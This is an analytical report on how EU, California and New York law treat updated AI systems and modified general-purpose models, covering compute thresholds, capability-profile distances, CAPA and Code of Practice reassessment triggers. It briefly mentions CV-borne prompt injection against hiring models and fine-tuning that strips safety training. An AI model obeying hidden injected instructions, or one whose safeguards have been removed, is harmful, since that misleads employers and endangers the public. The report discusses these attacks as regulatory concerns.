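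CERRE also does not estimate the added compliance cost, which would probably vary greatly between systems. A vendor of hiring software that kept its original test cases and results might only have to rerun the tests. The provider of a hospital triage system might need doctors to judge a new set of cases, because the mix of patients has changed. The largest cost would come when a change counted as a substantial modification, since the provider would then need a new conformity assessment for a product its customers were already using.

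In return, providers would get some certainty about dates. If twelve minor updates over a year add up to a substantial modification, the provider has been selling an unassessed system for part of that year, but it may be impossible to tell when this began. A fixed review date would at least limit how long it could continue.

Providers already have to monitor their high-risk systems after sale. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. If the template included a regular comparison with the assessed baseline, it would provide much of what CERRE proposes with little extra work.

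A vendor's comparison can still miss changes the vendor doesn't know about. For example, the retailer may have retrained its copy of the tool and moved the cut-off. CERRE finds nothing in the Act that directly requires third parties to tell the original provider when they modify a system.

### Methods from cybersecurity and medical devices

The amended Act still requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply the provisions on substantial modification, as the Commission's *Article 96* page shows. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a page on a Portuguese government website, lists guidance on updates and modifications to existing systems among the planned documents.

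In June 2026, CERRE described the AI Office as still developing the guidelines on substantial modification, and the Commission does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. By June, the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Regulation 2026/1744 sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the AI Act fits together with other product laws, but sets no deadline for those on substantial modification.

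CERRE recommends that the AI Office learn from two existing documents. One is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, whose definition of substantial modification has the same structure as the AI Act's. Under the draft, a software update is substantial, rather than routine, if it introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Developers consider a non-exhaustive list of factors, such as whether the update opens a new route for attackers, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. The draft includes worked examples of both kinds of update.

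The other document comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which issues guidance on EU medical-device law. It gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes and a flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant.

The cybersecurity method would work quite well on some points for the hiring vendor's new model. The vendor would consider whether applicants could now manipulate the ranking with instructions hidden in a CV. If they could, replacing the model would count as a substantial modification. But the method would need new factors to cover fairness, because a model can rank older applicants too low without any attacker. CERRE accepts this limit and values the draft more for its method than for its thresholds.

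A flowchart makes two engineers more likely to reach the same answer, and CERRE thinks engineering teams as well as lawyers should be able to use guidelines. But a flowchart's results depend on how well its designers foresaw the changes people would make. A box labelled "new version of the same model" would be little use for language models, because a new version can be a minor correction or an almost entirely different model. CERRE proposes combining general criteria with a typology and lists of examples, which seems sensible if somebody keeps the lists up to date.

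If the AI Office adopted the cybersecurity draft's focus on new or increased risks, a change that only lowered risks would no longer be substantial. This would also largely settle the question about improvements. CERRE favours aligning the two laws so that companies covered by both don't have to run conflicting assessments.

Under Regulation 2026/1744, a high-risk AI system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. If a hiring tool still satisfies those conditions after a security patch, the patch should not affect the tool's compliance with the cybersecurity requirements. It could still affect accuracy or robustness, which the AI Act covers separately.

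The medical guidance is narrower than CERRE's use of it might suggest. As its title indicates, it explains which changes matter under a transitional provision for devices certified under older EU directives. The AI Act's closest equivalent is its separate rule for systems that were on sale before the high-risk requirements applied.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), a system released before the high-risk requirements start to apply comes under them only if its design later undergoes "significant changes". Those requirements start to apply to hiring tools on 2 December 2027. The Act's outright prohibitions apply to older systems even without such changes.

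The exemption now covers more systems than it did when the EU first agreed it. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, which the law firm wrote before the final amendments, noted that the exemption covered only systems released before 2 August 2026, even though the requirements were moving to 2027. The vendor of a hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had more time to comply but no exemption. Regulation 2026/1744 tied the cut-off to the new start dates, which gave vendors of hiring tools sixteen more months to release systems that qualify.

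Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption covers every unit of the same "type and model" if the provider lawfully released at least one before the cut-off. A vendor that sells its first licence on 1 December 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to private employers indefinitely, while a competitor that launches a better tool two days later must meet all the high-risk requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

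The relation between "significant changes" and "substantial modification" is not entirely clear. Recital 177 of the original Act calls them "equivalent in substance", but it covers significant changes in a system's "design or intended purpose", while Article 111(2) mentions only designs. If a retailer starts using an old hiring tool for promotions without altering the software, the tool loses its Article 111(2) exemption according to the recital but keeps it on a literal reading of the article. The EU rewrote Article 111(2) in 2026 and again left out purpose, and Recital 39 of the amending act also refers only to design.

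Recital 39 is not entirely consistent about when the exemption ends. It first states that the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", then that any significant change ends it. A system that receives a minor bug fix would keep the exemption only under the second wording. The article itself refers to significant changes, so such a fix should not end the exemption.

A bigger difficulty is that the definition of substantial modification compares a change with what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment. An old hiring tool never had such an assessment under the Act, so it has no assessed purpose, no recorded compliance that a change could affect, and no list of planned changes. A strict reading gives the vendor of an old system less room for routine retraining than a competitor whose assessment planned for it. A more practical approach would compare the changed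 system with whatever design documents existed at the cut-off date. A vendor that wants to rely on the exemption would be wise to save a dated copy of those documents and the test results.

The rule gives vendors an incentive to leave old designs unchanged. Suppose a vendor discovers in 2028 that its exempt hiring tool ranks applicants with foreign degrees too low. Retraining might fix the fault, but if it counts as a significant change, the vendor must also bring the entire product up to the Act's standards, with a risk-management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Adding a warning to the manual may be cheaper. Discrimination law will still give vendors a reason to fix such faults. Because the Act's requirements don't yet apply, nobody can say how often vendors will avoid making changes.

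The Commission could weaken the incentive to leave old systems unrepaired by stating that a correction which only reduces risk is not a significant change. If "significant change" is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", the exemption for old systems also depends on how "affects compliance" is read. On the widest reading, a vendor that repairs an old system loses its exemption, while a test based on increased risk would let it keep the exemption.

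A vendor that rents its language model from another company cannot always choose to leave its system unchanged, because it depends on that company to keep the old version running. When the supplier withdraws the model, the vendor must either stop selling the tool or install a successor, and installing a successor may well be a significant change in design.

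## When a changed general-purpose model counts as a new model

When a supplier withdraws a language model, each customer has to work out whether the replacement changes their own product. The supplier also has to know whether the law treats the replacement as a new model, because the AI Act regulates models separately from the products built on them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that runs on another company's model as "two distinct regulatory objects", for which different companies may be responsible.

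The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, have further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. Most of these duties apply to each model, so providers need to know when a changed model counts as a new one.

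### No intended purpose to compare with

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered whether the Act's definition of substantial modification could be used to decide when a changed general-purpose model counts as new. They found little in the definition that would transfer from high-risk systems to models.

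A change to a hiring tool's intended purpose can trigger a new assessment, but that test doesn't suit a general-purpose model, which has no specific intended purpose. The same model may draft contracts, write code and rank job applicants, and a customer's new use doesn't alter the model. Checking whether a change affects compliance doesn't help much either in deciding whether a model is new. A model that breaks the rules after an update may still be the same model, and because many of the duties concern documents, a provider could retrain a model heavily and remain compliant by updating its documentation.

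The exception for planned changes looks more promising. A provider could state in advance how much fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller set of data) it expects to do, and prepare for the effects. But it would need to know how far a given amount of fine-tuning can shift the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that puts a limit on this shift and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. In general, nobody can predict how a neural network will adapt to new data without first seeing the data.

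They also see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so a regulator has to choose a dividing line. It can base that line on how the developer changed the model or on how differently the model behaves afterwards. The Commission chose the first approach.

### Later versions from the same provider

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its "large pre-training run", the main round of training that gives it its general abilities. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. A company can therefore fine-tune a model, train it for months with rewards for good answers, and sell the result under a new name without legally creating a new model. If the company starts with a new pre-training run,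 it presumably has a new model, even if customers can hardly tell the two apart.

*EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compares the final guidelines with the draft. One difference it lists is that the final version explicitly limits the compute threshold for new models to outside modifiers. Development by the original provider never produces a new model, however much computing it takes.

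The Commission's reason is that developers build models in overlapping steps. They may train one model to imitate another (distillation), store a model's parameters at lower precision (quantisation), or merge the parameters of several models. It would be hard to say which of the results is a separate model. The pre-training rule is simpler, although it leaves some doubt about a small model that a provider pre-trains separately and then trains on a larger model's answers.

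A new version can be far more capable than its predecessor and still legally count as the same model. This is less of a problem for models with systemic risk, because their providers must assess and reduce risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. Releasing a much stronger version would surely be a key decision. More detailed rules determine what these providers must then test again. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must keep the documentation and copyright measures up to date, but has no comparable duty to assess the new version's risks.

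Later training can also move a model into the systemic-risk class. If a company uses 8×10²⁴ operations for pre-training and another 3×10²⁴ for later improvements, the total is 1.1×10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Providers of models below the threshold must therefore keep counting operations throughout the model's lifecycle, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

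A provider that released a model before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this extra time to the model's entire lifecycle, which they interpret broadly. A version released in 2026 therefore seems to qualify if its provider built it on a base model already on sale in July 2025, but a rival's new model, pre-trained in 2026, does not. Old high-risk systems lose their exemption after a significant change in design, whereas the provider of an old general-purpose model can apparently make any improvement without losing the later deadline.

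### When an outside modifier becomes the provider

Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission uses training compute as an indicator of such a change, and the threshold is met when the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

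If the original model was trained with 3×10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company that fine-tunes this model with 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the original amount, does not become a provider. It would become one only if the modification alone used more than 10²⁵ operations, the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk for an entire model.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would catch modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones. The April 2025 draft used a fixed threshold of about 3×10²¹ operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The 10²⁴-operation fine-tune would have used more than 300 times that amount.

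If modifiers can't find out or estimate how much compute went into training the original model, they use a third of the systemic-risk threshold (about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP) for a model with systemic risk. For other models, they use a third of 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that produces language as general-purpose.

Because of this fallback, a modification of the example model that takes 5×10²⁴ operations is below the line if the modifier knows the original figure but above it if the modifier doesn't. A supplier that keeps its training compute secret can therefore cause a customer that modifies its model to count as a provider. Even a disclosed figure is approximate, because the guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%. For a disclosed figure of 3×10²⁵, the true figure could be between 2.1×10²⁵ and 3.9×10²⁵, which would put the true line between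 7×10²⁴ and 1.3×10²⁵.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its modification and the data it used. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission presents this limit as support for innovation and expects modifiers to become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". But the limit applies only to the basic duties. Anyone who becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, such as the one in the example, must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks.

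The guidelines contain no method for adding up successive modifications. One company might modify a model using 20% of its original training compute, then pass it to a second company that uses another 20%. Neither company exceeds the one-third threshold, but together they have used 40%. Small updates to high-risk systems raise a similar problem when they accumulate.

It can also be unclear who made a modification. Many suppliers let customers upload data to fine-tune a model on the supplier's computers. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control of the model's weights may be an important factor. If a hiring vendor uploads 50,000 old CVs and the supplier keeps the weights, the fine-tuning may count as the supplier's own development, to which the one-third line doesn't apply.

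The vendor still has its duties for the hiring tool. Fine-tuning on 50,000 CVs takes far too little compute to create a new general-purpose model, but it may change how the tool ranks applicants enough to be a substantial modification of the tool.

The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have revised them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to April and July 2026, but the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025 and already contains the 10²³ criterion that Mayer Brown describes.

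The Commission may revise the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises a newer FAQ from the AI Office, which also links a modifier's duties to its operational control over the resulting model. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

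### How well compute tracks change

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but prefers it because providers can estimate it fairly easily and because one number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data.

Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy as training methods improve. The Act accounts for this by letting the Commission adjust the systemic-risk threshold as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient.

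If better methods achieve the same result with a tenth of the compute, a 10²⁴ fine-tune can do what used to take 10²⁵. The threshold for the example model stays the same, because it depends on how much compute the original developer used, perhaps two years earlier and with less efficient methods. The guidelines also let providers leave out compute used for research that leads to more efficient training, since it improves the model only "through lessons learnt by humans". In distillation, providers need not count the compute used to train the model being imitated, so a modifier can transfer abilities from a model that took a great deal of compute to train while recording only a small amount.

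Compute may still be a reasonable guide to the differences between models trained in the same year with similar methods. But the one-third rule can apply to a 2026 fine-tune of a 2024 model, and comparing their compute is less informative the more training methods have improved in between.

Some important changes need hardly any compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that it is much easier to remove skills or knowledge from a model than to add them. Quantisation can alter a model's behaviour without training. Low-rank adaptation, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, takes less compute than retraining the whole model, so the same amount of compute can produce changes of different sizes.

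The study proposes, but doesn't carry out, experiments to test how far such proxies can be trusted. Researchers would choose one technique, vary its settings systematically across several models and measure how much each model's behaviour changes. For instance, they might store three language models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter and compare each version with its original. A threshold for the technique would be justified only if the settings predicted the change in behaviour. The Commission's figure of one third rests on an "expectation" that this much additional training will change a model significantly, and the guidelines give no measurements to support it.

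### Comparing capability profiles

A regulator could instead measure behaviour directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to do this with capability profiles. Testers give a model tasks of graded difficulty and use its success rate at each grade to estimate its level in each of four cognitive domains. The four levels form the profile, and the distance between the old and new profiles shows how much the model has changed.

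One way to calculate the distance is to add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. Mathematicians call this the L1 distance. For profiles A and B with n capabilities, it is

d₁(A, B) = |A₁ − B₁| + |A₂ − B₂| + … + |Aₙ − Bₙ|

The maximum distance takes only the largest difference:

d∞(A, B) = max(|A₁ − B₁|, |A₂ − B₂|, …, |Aₙ − Bₙ|)

A model's profile might rise from (3, 4, 2, 5) to (3.3, 4.2, 2, 5) in a first update and to (3.6, 4.5, 2.4, 5) in a second. The L1 distance from the previous version is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for the first update and 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 for the second.

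| Comparison | L1 distance | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original and first update | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| First and second update | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Original and second update | 1.5 | 0.6 |

If the regulator sets an L1 threshold of 1.2, neither update counts as a new model when testers compare it with the version just before it, but the second does when they compare it with the original. A rule based on L1 distance must therefore specify the baseline as well as the threshold.

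Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the L1 distance because it accounts for every capability and because successive changes add up, as 0.5 and 1.0 do here. The sum equals the distance from the original model only while each capability keeps moving in the same direction. If a third update returned the first capability from 3.6 to 3, the three steps would total 2.1, but the model would be only 0.9 away from the original. The relevant figure for deciding whether the current model differs from the one that was tested is 0.9.

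The L1 distance can also understate a single large jump. With a threshold of 1.2, a model that gains 0.4 in all four capabilities counts as new because the total is 1.6, while a model that gains 1.1 in only one capability does not. The maximum distance would rank the second change as larger, so a regulator worried about one dangerous ability might reasonably prefer it, or use both. Both measures avoid a weakness of Ferrario's combined trustworthiness level, in which a gain in one area can hide a loss in another.

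### Comparing individual answers

Two versions of a model can have the same profile and still get different questions wrong, which testers can detect by comparing the versions question by question. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure called chance adjusted probability agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025 to compare pairs of models on multiple-choice tests.

For each question, testers record the probability that each model gives to every option. They multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products and average the sums over all questions. This gives the observed agreement. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that would be expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

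CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)w

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The factor w is the average, over all questions, of 1 divided by the number of wrong options. If both models average 0.8 on questions with four options, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.80, then CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43. A score of 0 indicates no more agreement than between independent models, and 1 indicates perfect agreement. A raw agreement of 80% thus shrinks to a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

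CAPA is awkward to use for deciding whether a model is new because it reaches 1 only if both models are always completely certain, even when they are identical. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the correct option on every question and divides the rest equally among three wrong ones. Compared with an exact copy of itself, its observed agreement is about 0.65, the same as the expected agreement, so its CAPA score is 0. A regulator would need to know how the original scores against itself before interpreting the score of a modified version. Testers can avoid the problem by using only each model's chosen answer and treating it as certain, but Goel and colleagues found this simpler version less informative.

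Goel and colleagues found that models grading other models' work favour those that resemble them on CAPA, and that a model gains less from training on the annotations of a similar model. Their evidence concerns pairs of models, so it doesn't show what CAPA score would separate an updated model from a new one.

CAPA can miss changes that a capability profile detects. If an update leaves a model's answers to all the easier questions unchanged but greatly improves its answers at the next level of difficulty, overall agreement may fall only slightly even though the model has become much more capable. The result also depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. Goel and colleagues suggested but did not test an adaptation for questions without fixed options, and most of the work people now give AI agents is open-ended in this way.

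Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by the wide range of tasks they can do. That is a good reason for classifying models this way, but a weaker one if the aim is safety, because a model's dispositions may change while its capabilities stay the same. For example, someone could fine-tune a model that refuses to explain how to acquire chemical weapons so that it answers. Its knowledge of chemistry would be the same, so its capability profile would hardly change, and CAPA would show little difference unless the test included such requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's "propensities (and hence risk)" can change in this way and suggest adding a propensity profile, but leave the details to future work.

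The study sets no threshold for any of these measures. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard choosing one as a policy decision that should draw on data about how many modified models each threshold would catch. The 1.2 in the example above is therefore arbitrary, and a regulator would have to defend whatever number it chose. The regulator would also have to pay for the tests or make someone else pay, whereas a compute estimate costs very little.

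### Whether to regulate the companies that modify models

The choice of measure also determines who has to comply. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, including people who don't retrain the model but build scaffolding, the software that lets it plan its work and use tools. Scaffolding can make a model far more useful or dangerous without using any training compute, and Pacchiardi and colleagues treat it as a change to the system, not the model.

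The main argument for regulating downstream developers is that they can undo the original developer's safety work, either on purpose or by accident while adapting the model for a legitimate use. Williams and colleagues cite work by Gade and colleagues on "cheaply removing" the safety training of Meta's Llama 2, and by Qi and colleagues on fine-tuning that weakens safeguards even when users don't intend it. If such changes are easy, duties on the original developer alone protect the public only until somebody modifies the model.

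One argument against placing duties on downstream developers is that they are numerous and range from individuals to large corporations in many countries. One set of rules is unlikely to suit them all, and the costs would fall hardest on the smallest. Many also lack the information or access to judge how their changes affect the underlying model. However, the duties need not be heavy. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes the duties for providers of general-purpose models as manageable.

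Regulators could instead require the original developer to guard against modifications, for instance by limiting which ones customers can make. This would concentrate the work in a few well-resourced companies, but they can't predict every modification and may forbid harmless ones as a precaution. Governments could also rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law, which would keep regulation narrow but might not reduce the risks enough.

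The case for placing duties on downstream developers is strongest for highly capable models with public weights, because the original developer cannot control how others change them. A company that runs all fine-tuning on its own computers can inspect the training data, test the modified model and switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things, and its built-in safeguards must withstand anyone's attempt to remove them.

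Williams and colleagues would begin with guidance for everyone and duties for the original developers. They would then add targeted duties for downstream developers who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level, such as testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities or reporting incidents. This order seems sensible because someone who removes safeguards to cause harm is unlikely to comply with such duties, so they would mainly help with well-meaning companies that make a model less safe by accident.

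The Commission's one-third rule instead applies to companies that spend enormous sums on a modification, which can probably afford to comply, and leaves out cheap changes that remove safeguards. The Commission may be able to act against these changes, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. But a company far below the compute threshold could reply that, according to the Commission's own FAQ, most fine-tuning would not make it a provider.

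## What frontier developers must reassess for a new model

Under EU law, a developer that keeps improving its own model doesn't create a new one. If only new models had to be reassessed, a company could train a model for another year and still rely on the old tests when selling it. Developers of the most capable models often release a successor within months, so they have separate duties that depend on what has changed.

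In the EU, these duties stem from the AI Act's requirement that providers of models with systemic risk evaluate those models and reduce the risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a company can do this. Signing the Code, which was finalized in July 2025, is voluntary. Following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but the AI Office uses it to assess companies that rely on it. California and New York instead require developers to publish what they do, without prescribing any particular test.

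### The model report

Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment. The signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every assessment must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

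The provider writes up the assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report. In it, the provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a provider might write that its conclusion about cyberattacks assumes the model cannot run code on outside computers. If the provider later gave the model that ability, it would have to revisit the conclusion.

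The report also contains all relevant test results, with comparisons between versions, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider must outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ, which gives the AI Office some notice of a successor before it exists.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code does not require the office's approval before release. The provider can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, the provider must send an interim report without delay, containing the justification but not necessarily the test results. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results. By contrast, a biometrics company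 that needs a notified body must get its certificate before it sells the system.

### When the report needs updating

After release, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the original report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
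- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Outside developments, such as better evaluation methods, suggest that the old assessment is materially inaccurate.

The triggers for updating a report are much broader than the legal test for a new model. Giving a model tools or extra computing power at the time of use doesn't increase its training compute, but either can require an updated report. An incident involving another company's model can also require one.

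If the provider deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report, though the 15-day extension is also available here.

The Code measures change against the justification in the report, not against the previous version. Small improvements therefore count once their combined effect undermines that justification, even if no single update would. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification is less clear on this point. However, the provider still has to notice the combined effect. Signatories must run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify, and widen the assessment if the results warrant it.

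A full assessment doesn't always mean repeating every test. The provider can keep any parts of the model's previous assessments that are "still appropriate", a concession like the Blue Guide's. An upgraded version is legally the same model, so its predecessor's tests count among its previous assessments. On a literal reading, a model with a new pre-training run has no previous assessments to keep. Whether old results are reliable evidence about the new version is a separate, scientific question.

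For its most capable models, a provider must send an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has prompted one. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The second exception saves work on a model about to be surpassed, but the provider may keep selling that model alongside the new one.

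Under the transparency chapter, as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy, signatories must also update their ordinary technical documentation for new versions of a model and keep earlier editions until ten years after the model's release. A company that builds on the model can request the information meant for it and normally receives it within 14 days. This could help the vendor of a hiring tool compare an old model with its replacement, but the supplier only has to provide the information on request and doesn't have to warn anyone.

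### The route for "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code sets lighter requirements for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. The provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for the lighter requirements on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

It starts by choosing a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- The reference model was on the market before the publication of the Code's safety chapter, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its report.
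- The provider has sufficient visibility into the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the provider has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

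The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- After identifying the risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- On relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
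- The provider knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The provider must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluators for that risk. The provider doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to it after release, or publish a summary of its model report. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider also doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates. The provider must still write a model report that explains how both models meet their conditions, and the Code doesn't remove the duty to run internal evaluations.

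The lighter route therefore reduces outside scrutiny more than it reduces testing. This is an odd choice, because the exemption depends on the provider's own claim that two models are alike, and an outside evaluator could check that claim fairly easily by rerunning the lightweight benchmarks.

Few flagship successors are likely to qualify, because companies usually release them for their greater capabilities. The route better suits a smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model. It could also help a company that trails the frontier, if it can inspect another developer's published model closely enough to use it as a reference.

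Like a capability profile, the benchmark condition can miss a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but refuses fewer dangerous requests. The condition on other differences covers tendencies and safeguards, but it depends mainly on what the provider knows, and a provider that tests refusals carelessly will know less. The duty to test how well safeguards withstand attack reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

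Small differences could also add up, as they can with high-risk systems, if each model became the reference for the next. The Code seems to prevent this, though not explicitly. A model released since July 2025 can serve as a reference only if it has gone through the full assessment, and another passage describes "similarly safe" models as ones for which the provider skipped or reduced parts of that assessment. The better reading is that such a model can't serve as a reference until the provider has completed those parts. It would help if the AI Office confirmed this.

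If a reference model loses its status, for example because of a serious incident, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The provider doesn't automatically have to withdraw the newer model during that time, but it must act if that model's own risks become unacceptable.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* have nearly identical triggers for publishing a transparency report. The developer must publish one before or when it releases "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one.

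The California law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's article *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The governor signed the amended version, which closely follows California's law, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

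Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. As in the EU, later training counts towards the total. If better methods let a company train a more capable successor from scratch with 8×10²⁵ operations, that successor would not need a transparency report, even if its weaker predecessor did.

A developer can provide most of the required content without running safety tests. It must publish facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage,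 in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack. Large developers can put all this information in a system card, the document commonly published with a new model to describe its testing.

Neither law defines "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models but don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they apply.

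The laws also require a large developer to summarize whatever assessments its framework calls for, but they don't prescribe a fixed set of new tests. A developer could apparently reuse the previous model's results if its framework allowed this and its report wasn't misleading. It could also change the framework. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so it might release a model under a looser rule before publishing that rule.

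In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The smallest company the law treats as large has annual revenue of $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. A penalty of this size is unlikely to make a company delay an important release, though the publicity might.

Unlike California's law, New York's creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services with authority to adopt rules. This could matter for successor systems because the office could probably clarify what "substantially modified" means without new legislation.

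Neither state requires a transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally, because "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. Large developers must still describe how they manage the catastrophic risks of internal use. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, by default every three months. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office must agree to it.

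Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The report supports mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The federal government may override these state laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), another law firm's article, describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Such an order can lead to lawsuits but doesn't repeal state laws. Congress can override them, and in June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would do so temporarily. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington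 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

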